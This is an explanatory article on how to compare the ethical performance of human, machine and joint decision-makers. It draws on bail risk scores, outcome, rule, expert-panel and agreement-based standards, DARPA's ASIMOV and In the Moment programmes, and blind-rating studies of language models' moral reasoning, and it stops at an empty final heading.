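# Comparing the Ethical Performance of Human, Machine and Joint Human-Machine Decision-Makers

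## The three kinds of decision-maker and the parts of a comparison

A person, a machine, or the two together can make a decision that affects someone's life. Comparing their ethical performance means asking which does better by a moral standard when each faces the same kind of choice. The question arises when an institution that relies on human judgement considers adding software or letting the software decide, as in bail courts, lending, recruitment, medicine and public services. The people affected care about which mistakes a decision-maker makes and who is harmed by them, as well as how many it makes, so a count of mistakes does not settle the question.

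### One bail decision, made three ways

A court can release an arrested person on a written promise to return or require cash bail, a sum the person must deposit before going free. A judge can make this decision alone after reading the file. Alternatively, a formula can convert the defendant's age and criminal record into a risk score, and everyone above a cut-off fixed by the court automatically gets cash bail. The judge and the formula can also be used jointly, with the judge looking at the score before deciding.

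The judge without the score is the human-alone decision-maker, a person who decides without machine help. The automatic cut-off is the machine-alone decision-maker, a machine whose output is final. The judge who sees the score is part of a joint decision-maker, in which a person and a machine both shape the decision. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) uses the same division for the bail court of Dane County, Wisconsin, where a trial gave the judge a score in a random subset of hearings. "Machine" is used broadly here. The Dane County recommendation comes from a fixed formula, and the same researchers also tried a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) in the machine-alone role.

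Kentucky comes close to machine-alone bail decisions for part of its caseload. The Kentucky Court of Justice's *Pretrial Release Outcomes FY 2023-2024 Statewide* describes an "administrative release", without a bond hearing, for defendants who have a low or moderate risk rating, face none of the excluded charges and have never missed court or broken a condition of release. The practice became mandatory statewide at the start of 2017. Slides from the Kentucky Court of Justice (2026) add that a pretrial officer checks eligibility and that ineligible defendants go to a judge. The rule can therefore wrongly release someone but cannot wrongly impose bail, and it handles the easier cases. Comparing its error rate with that of the judges, who decide the remaining cases, would make the rule look better than it is.

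### Forms of joint decision

For decades, engineers have graded how work is divided between people and machines. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces this practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote control of undersea vehicles. Four forms of this division matter most for comparing ethical performance.

In the most common research set-up, the machine advises a person by supplying a prediction or recommendation. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes this advice as something the person may follow or ignore. The person decides every case, and a decision that differs from the recommendation is an override.

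In another arrangement, the person can approve or veto, and the machine's output stands unless someone stops it. Some courts already lean this way, treating the model's prediction as the presumptive answer and requiring judges to justify any override. For AI agents, meaning software that carries out multi-step tasks, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) calls this human role the "approver". The agent works by itself and asks for approval only at specified risky steps. A judge may have the same information under a veto rule as when the machine only advises, but under a veto rule, a judge who is tired and does nothing has adopted the machine's decision.

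Supervision is an even looser form of joint decision-making. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberately monitoring a system's operation and output, and intervening when professional judgement, set criteria or the law require it. The paper separates a task layer, where the work is done, from an oversight layer above it. A radiologist who reads a scan with the help of a program's warnings belongs to the task layer, while a senior colleague who audits those diagnoses belongs to the oversight layer. An evaluator therefore has to say whether the joint decision-maker includes the senior colleague. Oversight can also take time to have an effect, as when someone watches for drift over weeks and has the model retrained, which improves later decisions but not those already made.

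Finally, a person can delegate with instructions, stating a goal, a rule or a preference and leaving the cases to the machine. Feng and colleagues describe a version in which the agent plans and acts while the user comments and redirects, possibly with no means of taking over directly. This is hard to distinguish from a machine deciding alone, since somebody chose the cut-off in the automatic bail rule too. A workable test is whether the instructions vary with the person who gives them. If they do, harsh and lenient instructions will produce different decisions from the same software, so the evaluation should cover the instructions as well as the software.

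One machine can serve in all four arrangements. Feng and colleagues argue that how far an agent acts without its user is a design decision, separate from how capable it is. A result for one arrangement therefore says little about another, and there is experimental evidence of how far apart they can be. Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, asked 1,156 online participants to estimate the chance that defendants would miss court or face a new arrest before trial. Each participant judged 40 defendants from the same pool of 300, and the risk score never changed. Only its presentation did. Green and Chen graded the estimates from 0 to 1 by their closeness to what had actually happened:

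| Arrangement | Average grade |
|---|---|
| Participant without the score | 0.750 |
| Participant told the outcome after each case | 0.751 |
| Participant shown the score as a number | 0.774 |
| Participant estimates first, then sees the score and may revise | 0.782 |
| Score by itself | 0.803 |

Telling people the outcomes removed nearly all the benefit of the score, apparently because many of them began to answer with 0% or 100%. Racial differences in the score's influence also varied between arrangements. When the score was higher than people's unaided estimates, it raised their estimates more for Black defendants than for white ones. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the score and 1 means adopting it, that gap was 0.38 with the plain number and 0.07 when participants had to commit to an estimate first. The participants were lay people making estimates for small payments, so the figures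 do not carry over to judges. They do show that "a person with this score" can describe several different decision-makers, depending on the arrangement.

Whether a decision is joint also depends on the person. *Algorithmic and Economic Perspectives on Fairness* (2019) cites work by Stevenson and Doleac on sentencing in Virginia, where only some judges appeared to take the new risk assessments into account. The others were nominally joint decision-makers but apparently still decided alone.

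### What ethical performance is

Ethical performance is how well a set of decisions meets a stated moral standard. The standard can cover the harms that result from the decisions, how those harms are distributed among people, and whether the decisions respect rules and reasons. Evaluators measure performance over a set of decisions because a single good outcome may be luck, and they need a stated standard to score the decisions against.

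Accuracy is part of this, and often the easiest part to measure. It counts right and wrong decisions but treats all errors alike, although a bail court can make two kinds. A false positive is an unwarranted burden, such as bail for a defendant who would not have offended. A false negative is a failure to act when action was warranted, such as release followed by an offence. The terms come from classification, and calling bail the "positive" decision does not imply approval.

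Suppose there are 1,000 defendants, 500 from each of two groups, and that 100 in each group would offend if released. The following figures are invented, and the false negatives are split evenly between the groups.

| Decision-maker | Wrong decisions | False positives, group A | False positives, group B | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 100 | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| Score alone | 100 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
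| Judge with score | 100 | 70 | 10 | 20 |

All three decision-makers are right 90% of the time, but the judge alone lets 60 future offenders go and needlessly burdens 40 people, while the score alone lets 20 go and burdens 80. Choosing between these two requires a loss ratio, which is the harm assigned to one false positive divided by the harm assigned to one false negative. The judge with the score (bottom row) makes exactly as many errors of each kind as the score alone, but a harmless defendant now has a 17.5% risk of bail in group A and a 2.5% risk in group B. This difference is a group disparity, which the table's totals don't show.

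In this example, people make decisions that are not even-handed despite using an even-handed score. *Algorithmic and Economic Perspectives on Fairness* makes the general point that any fairness in an algorithm's output may not carry over to the actual decisions unless the person strictly follows the recommendation. Conversely, a biased score does not necessarily leave defendants worse off than they were with unaided judges.

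It is harder to tabulate whether a decision followed the rules and was made for good reasons. Green and Chen point out that procedural justice requires decisions to be consistent and correctable as well as accurate and fair. If a judge sets bail because she dislikes a defendant's accent, and the defendant would in fact have offended if released, the decision raises her accuracy. By any standard that considers reasons, she has still decided badly, and so would a machine that relied on a proxy for race.

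### Seeming moral and being a moral agent

How moral a decision-maker appears to onlookers is separate from how ethically it performs. Studies such as *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* examine what people attribute to a machine, and a fluent justification may make a machine seem more moral without changing its decisions about, for example, who gets bail. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a review of the empirical literature, reports that findings on perceived fairness vary between fields and even between two hiring algorithms. An institution may have good reason to care about public trust, but it should not label a measure of trust as ethical performance.

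A comparison of ethical performance can leave open whether the decision-maker is a moral agent. Nobody takes a bail formula for a moral agent, and the table above would be the same if it were one. It is more tempting to confuse moral agency with ethical performance when the decision-maker is a language model. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that if moral competence requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others, current models do not have it. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) uses a more modest definition from Haas and colleagues, in which moral competence is the capacity to produce acceptable outputs for morally appropriate reasons. A model might produce acceptable outputs without meeting this definition, by imitating the surface of moral reasoning with nothing stable behind it.

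Competence in this modest sense matters when a comparison extends beyond the cases an evaluator has scored. Performance describes only those cases, while competence is a ground for expecting similar results on others. In an account from the University of Alabama at Birmingham (UAB), the researchers who published a roadmap in *Nature* for testing models call proof of competence probably the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale. A model can perform well without that proof. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) found that rubrics by frontier models for analysing moral cases captured 83 to 89% of the considerations in rubrics written by people. This is a strong result about output, but the paper treats the relation between performance and genuine competence as an open philosophical question.

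### The choices behind a ranking

An evaluator has to settle six things before any ranking comes out, and each of them can reverse it.

The reference standard is whatever a study uses to call a decision right or wrong. Lai and colleagues found that studies define reoffending in several ways: any new arrest within two years, only a violent one, or an offence or missed court date before trial. Releasing a defendant who misses a hearing but commits no crime is a mistake under the last definition and correct under the others, so changing the definition can favour the decision-maker who best predicts missed hearings. Studies also usually judge a decision only by what the defendant would do after release, a limitation Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge in their own approach. Bail therefore counts as correct even for someone who would have offended with or without it.

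The scale puts different harms into common units. In the invented table, whether the judge alone or the score alone ranks higher depends on the loss ratio. The required level is the standard each decision-maker must meet. A machine that does better than the average judge passes if the standard is current practice, but it may fail if the standard is a fixed limit on wrongful bail or if people hold machines to a stricter standard.

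The next part of a comparison is the decision set, which consists of the cases on which a decision-maker is scored and the information and options available in each. According to MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, the two experiments in *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) found that language models generally outscored non-expert people on standard ethical vignettes, but several did significantly worse than people on new scenarios that buried the morally relevant facts among irrelevant ones. Newer models may do better on such scenarios, but the experiments still show that the choice of cases can change which decision-maker scores higher.

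Some outcomes can't be observed because of the decision itself, a problem known as selective labels. When a judge sets bail for a defendant, nobody learns what the defendant would have done if released without it. A strict judge may therefore look wise or cruel depending on whether the evaluator assumes that most such defendants were dangerous. Green and Chen avoided this problem by using only defendants whom courts had released, whose outcomes were known, but this excluded everyone the courts had kept in jail.

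The last choice is how to pair the person with the machine. In Green and Chen's experiment, people who saw the score and received feedback on outcomes were hardly more accurate than unaided people, while those who made their own estimate before seeing the score were clearly more accurate. A study that tested only the first arrangement would therefore have reached a different conclusion about whether the score helps than one that tested only the second.

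## Choosing what counts as an ethically right decision

An evaluator can use later outcomes, compliance with law or rules, the verdict of an expert panel, or agreement with a chosen person or group as the reference standard for an ethically right decision. These standards can conflict. Suppose a judge releases a defendant without bail despite a high risk score, and the defendant returns to court with no new arrest. Judged by the outcome, she decided well. But the court's rules may have required bail for that charge, a panel of five senior judges might have split three to two on the file, and the colleague whose judgement the court trusts most might have set bail.

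### Later outcomes

Here the evaluator records what followed each decision, such as a new arrest, a missed hearing or an unpaid loan. A release counts as right if the event did not follow, and the score is the share of decisions that match the outcomes. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025), which simulates how judges respond to algorithmic advice, starts from pretrial recommendations that matched recorded outcomes only about 54% of the time. Such a score is hard to interpret by itself. If a court wants bail for everyone with at least a one-in-three chance of offending, up to two-thirds of the people required to post bail would not have offended. Each of them counts as an error, even though the court applied its threshold as intended.

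Judging decisions by their outcomes keeps opinions of the decision out of the score, so a machine can visibly outperform every judge. But recorded outcomes still depend on human decisions. A rearrest requires someone to report an offence, or a patrol to notice it, and an officer to make the arrest. Suppose two districts each have 1,000 released defendants, of whom 200 offend again. If police catch half of these offenders in the first district and a quarter in the second, the records will contain 100 rearrests in the first and 50 in the second. A model trained on earlier records of this kind will rate defendants from the first district as twice as risky, and its predictions will look accurate when checked against the new records. A judge who correctly estimates the same risk in both districts will look less accurate.

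An evaluator who uses arrests as a stand-in for offending introduces proxy bias, because the gap between the two differs between groups. Outcome standards based on arrests therefore favour a machine trained on arrest records, because it has learned the same distortions. Using convictions instead would remove some mistaken arrests, but it would also make the record depend on the decisions of prosecutors and courts.

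### Compliance with law or rules

An evaluator can measure compliance without waiting for outcomes, by recording the facts that a rule refers to and what the decision-maker did, then counting the decisions that broke the rule. Machines have an advantage when the rule is mechanical. An automatic bail cut-off follows its own rule every time, while a judge who makes a humane exception breaks the rule. When a rule contains a word like "reasonable" or "proportionate", somebody has to decide what the rule requires before anyone can count violations. That person is usually a lawyer, who may well reason as the human decision-makers do.

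Correct decisions are even harder to identify in court proceedings. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that nothing outside legal procedure can establish that a judicial decision was correct. An appeal can overturn a ruling, but it is also a legal procedure. An evaluator who scores judges by how often higher courts uphold them is therefore measuring agreement with higher courts rather than correctness.

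Laux and Ruschemeier mainly discuss the EU AI Act, which requires human oversight for high-risk systems. The Act divides responsibility between the provider, who develops a system, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it. It gives no specific guidance on how much unequal treatment is acceptable, so the two can hold different standards of fairness. In an example that Laux and Ruschemeier take from Langer and colleagues, the provider of recruitment software decides that a minority group's selection rate must be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Ten men and ten women apply, and the software picks four men and three women for interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the shortlist fails the provider's test by one candidate, but the deployer's recruiter may still judge it fair.

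According to Laux and Ruschemeier, the provider's number does not bind the recruiter, who must instead consider EU non-discrimination law. That law has so far relied less on statistics than on context and judicial intuition. If the recruiter leaves the shortlist as it is, a study that adopts the provider's test will record a failure of oversight, perhaps caused by over-reliance on the software, while a study that adopts the deployer's view will record a sound joint decision. If the recruiter overrides the software and invites a fourth woman, the first study will record a success and the second an unnecessary correction.

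### ASIMOV and compliance in autonomous weapons

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, is trying to quantify compliance. Its *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024) invited bids for a two-year programme on benchmarks for autonomous weapons. The benchmarks are meant to measure how ethically difficult a scenario is and how ready a system is to perform in it. ASIMOV does not develop weapons or algorithms.

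Its contractors have to break down the Defense Department's five principles for AI (responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable) into things a tester can observe. The boundaries are military doctrine, international humanitarian law, rules of engagement and any ethical standards someone can list. Suggested observations include whether a target is on a no-strike list, how much collateral damage to expect, whether the force is proportional and whether the system had an alternative. Testers then make simulated scenarios harder, for instance by cutting communications, changing the rules of engagement or adding enemy deception. A measure of difficulty would also help in situations like Kentucky's, where the automatic release rule handles easier cases than the judges do.

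DARPA's *ASIMOV* programme page describes adherence to the commander's intent as a key facet of the work. The standard therefore combines law and obedience, which can conflict. The solicitation plans for later scenarios with commands that present dilemmas under humanitarian law, but a benchmark can score those only after someone has decided which of the two takes priority.

DARPA also wants access to a system's intermediate steps, through what it calls test ports, so that testers can assess ethical performance separately from technical performance. A weapon that fires on a bus because it mistook it for a tank has a technical fault, while one that correctly identifies the bus and still fires has an ethical one. Human soldiers have no test ports, so a benchmark that relies on test ports would need a substitute, such as interviews, to score people and machines together.

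The programme's numerical targets apply to the benchmarks, not the weapons. Coverage, the share of scenarios that a benchmark can measure, has a target of 80% in the first phase and 95% in the second. Repeatability has targets of 68% and then 95%. In DARPA's example, a benchmark that gives the same scores to 30 of 50 slightly varied scenarios has a repeatability of 60%. Elsewhere, the same document defines repeatability as how often the benchmark returns the *correct* level. This is a different property, because a benchmark could return the same wrong level all 50 times. Detecting that error would require a separate reference standard.

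DARPA (2024) announced seven contracts for its ASIMOV programme in December. The programme's manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible." Neither the announcement nor the programme page reports any evaluation results. ASIMOV therefore offers ideas about how to measure ethical readiness, but no evidence yet on whether any weapon is ethically ready or how it would compare with a soldier.

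### The verdict of an expert panel

When outcomes are an unreliable guide and no rule covers the case, evaluators often turn to experts. The experts record what they would decide in each case, and a decision counts as right if it matches their consensus. For example, the trade outlet HealthExec reported a test of an app for triage, the sorting of patients by urgency, against the consensus of five hospital doctors. The app matched the consensus in 44 of 50 cases, while individual clinicians matched it in 40. The test concerned clinical decisions, but ethical decisions can be scored the same way.

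The app's six misses could be six mistakes. They could also include cases in which the app was right and the five doctors were wrong, and the score cannot tell these apart. This puts a ceiling on what a machine can be seen to achieve. Assume that each case has two options and a right answer, that the panel finds it in a share *q* of cases, and that the machine finds it in a share *a*, with errors unrelated to the panel's. The machine's measured score is then

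*aq* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *q*).

The machine's score is the share of cases in which it and the panel are both right, plus the share in which both are wrong and so agree. If the panel is right 90% of the time, a flawless machine scores 90% and a machine that is right 95% of the time scores 86%. A machine that reproduces the panel's opinions, including its errors, scores 100%. The score therefore becomes more misleading as the machine's reasons for departing from the panel improve.

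Using an expert panel's verdict as the standard thus favours people who trained in the same tradition as the experts, and machines trained on such people's verdicts. Such a machine may even score higher than each individual expert without using any knowledge the experts lack. One doctor has off days and personal quirks, which a consensus averages out, as does a machine trained on many doctors' verdicts. But if all the doctors underrate pain in a certain group of patients, the consensus keeps that error and the machine is marked correct for copying it, a problem known as label bias.

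An evaluator can reduce the problem by having the panel reconsider disagreements after reading the machine's reasons, or by having new judges rate both decisions without knowing who made them. Varying the standard also helps. *Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2024) tests language models on choosing which of two patients a clinician should see first, and one of its research questions is how changing the gold standard affects the models' measured performance. A ranking that stays the same when the panel changes is less likely to be an artefact of one panel's habits.

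### When competent judges disagree

The formula above assumes that each case has a right answer. In many moral cases, experienced people reach different verdicts without any of them making a mistake, and an evaluator has to decide how to handle those cases. Taking a majority vote hides the disagreement. In an invented example, ten medics say which of two patients they would treat first in each of 100 cases. All ten agree in 60 cases and split six to four in the other 40. No medic recommends leaving both patients untreated.

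A nurse agrees with the medics in 57 of the 60 cases where they are unanimous. In the split cases, she sides with the majority 16 times and the minority 22 times, and twice she leaves both patients. A program agrees with the medics in 54 of the unanimous cases. In the split cases, it sides with the majority 32 times and the minority 8 times.

| Scoring method | Nurse | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Majority verdict counts as right | 73% | 86% |
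| Credit equals the share of medics who agree | 75.4% | 76.4% |
| Split cases excluded | 95% | 90% |
| Choices that no medic supports | 5 | 6 |

Scoring by majority vote puts the program well ahead of the nurse, mostly because it counts 22 of the nurse's defensible choices as errors. Scoring each choice by its share of the verdicts gives partial credit for those 22 and cuts the program's lead to one point. The highest possible score with this second method is 84%, because even the best choice in a split case earns only 0.6, so scores are best compared with 84% rather than 100%.

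Excluding the split cases puts the nurse ahead. This is reasonable for checking basic competence, but it also discards the two cases in which she left both patients, a choice every medic would have condemned. It is also open to abuse unless the evaluator sets the exclusion rule before seeing anyone's decisions. Reporting the split cases and the rest separately is safer. *Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models* similarly tests whether agreement is higher for pairs of patients that people find obvious than for pairs close to a toss-up.

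The last row counts only clear violations and treats every choice with some support as acceptable. This suits minimum requirements such as a no-strike list. The result depends on how much support is required, because one eccentric medic in ten can make almost any choice acceptable. This standard can also miss discrimination, since a program that followed the majority for male patients and the minority for female patients might never make a choice that all ten medics reject.

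### In the Moment and agreement with a chosen person

Another way to handle disagreement is to choose a person or group whose judgement to follow, instead of looking for a common verdict. The evaluator records how they decide a series of test cases and scores other decision-makers by how closely their decisions match. This standard favours a machine built to imitate the chosen person over an equally competent human colleague with different priorities.

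In the Moment, a second DARPA programme, works this way. DARPA (2022) introduced it by observing that two seasoned military leaders may decide differently in the same situation, and that there is often no single right answer. The programme began with triage by small military units. *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) describes the programme's main measure as an alignment score between a person and an algorithm, based on attributes such as tolerance for risk or rule-following. The hypothesis is that people will trust an algorithm that decides as they do, meaning that they will be willing to delegate difficult decisions to it.

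In *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024), Hu, Ray and colleagues built a dataset of 62 triage scenarios. They labelled the choices with six attributes, including fairness, utilitarianism and moral desert, the idea that people's conduct affects what they deserve. The researchers instruct a language model to be high or low on an attribute and count how often it picks the corresponding answer. The same model can therefore be accurate both when told to weigh desert heavily and when told to ignore it. In a scenario from *ALIGN* (2025), a thief has worse injuries than the person who tried to stop him. The unadjusted model treats the thief first because of his injuries, but a model given a different alignment target treats the other patient first, and each choice is correct for its own target.

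Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, explain how their team, one of the programme's contractors, scores a match. A person answers a series of triage dilemmas, and the answers become a probability distribution that shows both the person's usual priority and how much it varies. The team does the same for the algorithm and compares the two by Jensen-Shannon divergence. For distributions *P* and *Q* with average *M*, this is

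½ Σ *P* log₂(*P*/*M*) + ½ Σ *Q* log₂(*Q*/*M*),

which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. Suppose a medic gives priority to saving the most lives in 70% of dilemmas. An algorithm that always does so has a divergence of 0.17 from the medic, while one that does so in 70% of dilemmas has a divergence of 0. The second is the better match even if it makes its exceptions in the wrong dilemmas, because the distribution records how often the medic made exceptions and not where.

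Unlike ASIMOV, In the Moment has published results, and they are mixed. Cohn and colleagues first tested 32 medics, doctors, nurses and paramedics on two attributes, the priority given to saving the most lives and the priority given to patients' later quality of life. Alignment did not significantly predict trust for either. In a further study with revised scenarios, alignment predicted trust and delegation for saving the most lives but not for quality of life. The team then devised a new way of measuring the attributes and re-scored the same study, and alignment predicted trust and delegation for both. Since the weak result prompted the new method, the finding for quality of life needs confirmation with new participants.

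The programme's own evaluation team reports stronger figures. In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues found that 64 military medical personnel chose an algorithm aligned with them over an unadjusted one in 85% of forced choices. *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, by Kitware, another contractor, gives 85% as the target for the programme's second phase, up from 60%. In the evaluation team's study, alignment correlated only weakly with trust ratings (0.22 and 0.23), accounting for about 5% of the variation in trust. Dstl, the British defence laboratory, held further trials with DARPA in October 2025 and expects them to help answer questions about AI and trust.

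These results measure trust, so they don't show whether the triage was right. One attribute that McVay and colleagues measured is affiliation focus, the extent to which a medic puts patients from the medic's own unit first. An algorithm aligned with a medic who strongly favours his own unit scores highly for doing the same, but those decisions would violate a rule that only medical need may determine the order of treatment. The programme also had not settled whose attributes an algorithm ought to have. "We need to understand what to align to," DARPA wrote in *HR0011SB20254-10 Predictive Architectures for Decision-Making (PPADM)* (2025), a set of answers for companies interested in related research.

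## Blind ratings of human and machine moral judgement

In a blind rating, people compare decisions or arguments without knowing which came from a person and which from a machine. The raters' preferences serve as the standard, so the method needs no answer key and suits questions on which moral theories disagree. Recent studies apply it mainly to language models, whose written answers are enough like a person's to keep the comparison blind.

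### The moral Turing test and its comparative form

In Alan Turing's 1950 test, judges question a person and a machine and try to tell which is which. In *Prolegomena to any future artificial moral agent*, Allen, Varner and Zinser (2000) adapted it to ethics. In their moral Turing test, the conversation covers only moral questions, and the machine passes if judges identify it no more often than they would by guessing. The test is attractive because the judges don't have to settle which ethical theory is correct.

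Someone can talk well about morality and behave badly, so Allen and colleagues also considered a version of the test based on actions. Judges read pairs of descriptions of real, morally significant acts, one by a person and one by a machine, with all identifying details removed. But judges could identify a machine because it behaves better than people do. If a clerk and a program each handle 100 benefit claims and only the clerk ever loses his temper with applicants, judges will soon recognise the program by its patience, and it will fail the test.

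Allen and colleagues therefore proposed the comparative moral Turing test, in which judges say whether one agent acted less morally than the other. The machine passes if they do not rate it as less moral than the person, even if they recognise it as the machine.

Whether a program passes still depends on the person it is compared with, so a program that does better than a callous clerk may treat applicants badly. Counting preferences can also hide a rare disaster. If judges prefer the program's decision in 95 pairs and the clerk's in five, the program passes easily, even if its decision in one of those five pairs wrongly cut off a family's only income.

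### GPT-4 and the philosophy students

Aharoni and colleagues (2024) ran what they believed to be the first systematic trial of both forms, reported in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*. They collected short explanations of why ten acts were or were not wrong. Five of the acts broke moral rules, such as robbing a passer-by at gunpoint, and five broke only social conventions, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. Sixty-eight undergraduates in an introductory philosophy course wrote the human explanations, and trained raters picked the best one for each act. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, generated the machine explanations, and the researchers kept its first answer each time.

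A representative sample of 299 US adults completed the survey, and 286 remained after attention checks. They read the ten pairs of passages without labels. For each pair, they chose one passage or stated no preference on each of ten qualities. Only seven suspected that a machine had written any of the passages.

Participants agreed with GPT-4's answers more than with the student answers, and rated GPT-4 as more virtuous, intelligent, fair, trustworthy and rational, and as a better person. They saw no reliable difference in compassion, emotion or bias. Out of ten pairs, the average participant chose GPT-4 as more intelligent in only about three more pairs than the student, and as more virtuous in only about one more.

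The researchers then revealed that a chatbot had written one passage in each pair and asked participants to identify it. They had predicted that people would do no better than chance, but 80.1% of participants were right more than half the time. GPT-4 therefore failed the original test but passed the comparative one. Allen and colleagues had foreseen a similar result for a machine that people judge to be better than a human. Aharoni and colleagues suggest that participants may have recognised GPT-4's passages because they seemed better.

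The result is dated, since OpenAI has replaced GPT-4 several times. It was also limited at the time. Few people dispute that armed robbery is wrong, so participants were mostly comparing explanations of verdicts they already shared. With 286 raters, the study gives a precise estimate of how people react to these ten pairs of answers, but little evidence of how they would have rated ten other answers from students or from GPT-4. The choice of students also matters, but it may not explain the whole result. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* cites work by Dillion and colleagues (2025) in which a language model rivalled an expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise.

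### Five dimensions of moral competence

Asking raters only which answer they prefer overall does not show whether its author spotted the decisive fact or argued elegantly from a trivial one. In a study presented at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, Kilov and colleagues divided moral competence into five tasks: identifying the morally relevant features of a case, weighing them, explaining why each matters, reaching an overall judgement and noticing what further information would help. Raters compared two answers on each task separately, using questions that referred to both authors as "participants".

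The first experiment used 12 cases from published research. Six language models and 22 lay people answered them, and the researchers kept the best lay answer to each case. Another 590 people rated the answers. No model did significantly worse than the lay people on any of the five tasks, and GPT-4o did significantly better on four.

Kilov and colleagues then tested harder cases, in which the relevant facts were mixed with irrelevant ones. In life, a passer-by who finds an injured person in the street has to notice the injury and disregard the lighting and the day of the week. The writer of a standard moral vignette has already decided which facts matter and left out most of the others, so a model doesn't have to pick them out. The model may also have been trained on published vignettes. For the second experiment, the researchers took 30 narratives from an unpublished collection, had GPT-4o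 remove morally loaded language, and asked an expert in moral philosophy to choose 12. This time professional philosophers wrote answers, as did the models and a new group of lay people, and 586 new raters compared them.

The researchers analysed the ratings with a Bradley-Terry model, a standard method for ranking competitors from paired contests. It gives each author a strength β, and the probability that a rater prefers author *i* to author *j* is

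1 / (1 + e^(−(β*ᵢ* − β*ⱼ*))).

Lay people's strength is fixed at 0. GPT-4o had a strength of 0.33 at identifying relevant features in the published cases, so 58% of the time raters would prefer its answer to a lay person's. The table shows the other significant results for this task, converted in the same way.

| Author | Wins against lay answers, published cases | Wins against lay answers, new cases |
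|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | no clear difference |
| o1 | 56% | no clear difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Llama 3.3 | no clear difference | no clear difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | no clear difference | 45% |
| Philosophers | not included | no clear difference |

Four models did better than lay people on the published cases, but none did on the new ones, and three did worse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash were also worse than lay people at weighing the features. Nobody differed clearly from lay people in giving reasons or reaching a conclusion, and Gemini was better than them at noticing missing information. The models were therefore weaker at identifying what mattered, but argued from it about as well as people did.

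It is less certain that the hidden facts caused the reversal. The new cases were also unfamiliar to the models, the lay answers came from different people, and most of the raters now lived in the United Kingdom instead of North America. GPT-4o, whose answers were among those rated, had also edited the cases. A cleaner test would give the same authors and raters two versions of each new case, with and without the irrelevant details.

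The philosophers did no better than lay people on any task, contrary to the researchers' prediction. Blind ratings by lay people cannot show whether a good lay answer is as good as a philosopher's or whether lay raters do not recognise what a philosopher adds. The raters also did not agree very strongly with one another. In the second experiment, an average of 73% sided with the majority, but with eight or nine raters per comparison, random choices would produce an average majority of about 64%.

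### Evidence on 2026 models

No one appears to have published a replication of either study with 2026 models. The closest work is *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, co-written by Seth Lazar, who also worked on the five-dimension study. It covers newer systems such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, but uses an automated judge instead of blinded human raters.

Researchers disagree about which task to use when testing a model's moral reasoning. In MoReBench, an earlier benchmark, philosophers wrote checklists of what a good analysis of a dilemma should contain, and models wrote open-ended answers. Three leading models covered only 68 to 72% of the checklists. When *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* gave the models the philosophers' own task of writing a checklist, coverage rose to the 83 to 89% mentioned earlier. The paper attributes the increase to the change of task, because a sensible answer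 to a dilemma does not list every consideration, so an omission does not prove that the model missed it.

That is a fair objection to the earlier scores, but the new measure also has a problem. Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, covered 85.7% of the philosophers' points, while the far more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro covered 83.6%, so the measure is probably a poor way to compare moral skill. A checklist can score well by being long, but someone who has to act must pick out the few considerations that decide the case. The dilemmas were also carefully prepared, so the result doesn't show whether newer models would still fall behind when the relevant facts are hidden.

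### Fluent prose

Raters may prefer an answer because it is well written. In the study by Aharoni and colleagues, GPT-4's passages averaged 405 characters, within the 600-character limit the researchers had given it, and the students' averaged 324. The researchers corrected the grammar of both sets and removed phrases such as "in my opinion", but differences in vocabulary and structure remained. When asked afterwards how the passages differed, 70% of participants cited word choice and 70% cited length. GPT-4's lead was also larger for intelligence and rationality than for virtue, as one would expect if better writing accounted for part of it.

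Fluent writing cannot easily explain all of the results, though. The models in the five-dimension study lost their lead in the second experiment, even though they presumably wrote as fluently as in the first.

Kilov and colleagues propose having models rephrase human answers, or the reverse. Doing both would give four versions to compare: the person's reasons and the machine's reasons, each written in both styles. If raters prefer the machine's wording for both sets of reasons, style explains the preference. Researchers would have to check that the rewriting had not added or dropped a reason, because a model asked to rephrase an argument may also improve it.

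Writing style can also break the blinding. Few of Aharoni and colleagues' participants suspected a machine until the researchers mentioned one, but raters who now read chatbot prose every day may recognise it unprompted. People can judge the same text differently once they believe a machine wrote it. Evaluators can at least ask raters at the end who they thought wrote the texts, as Aharoni and colleagues did, and separately analyse the ratings of those who suspected a machine.

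### Talk and conduct

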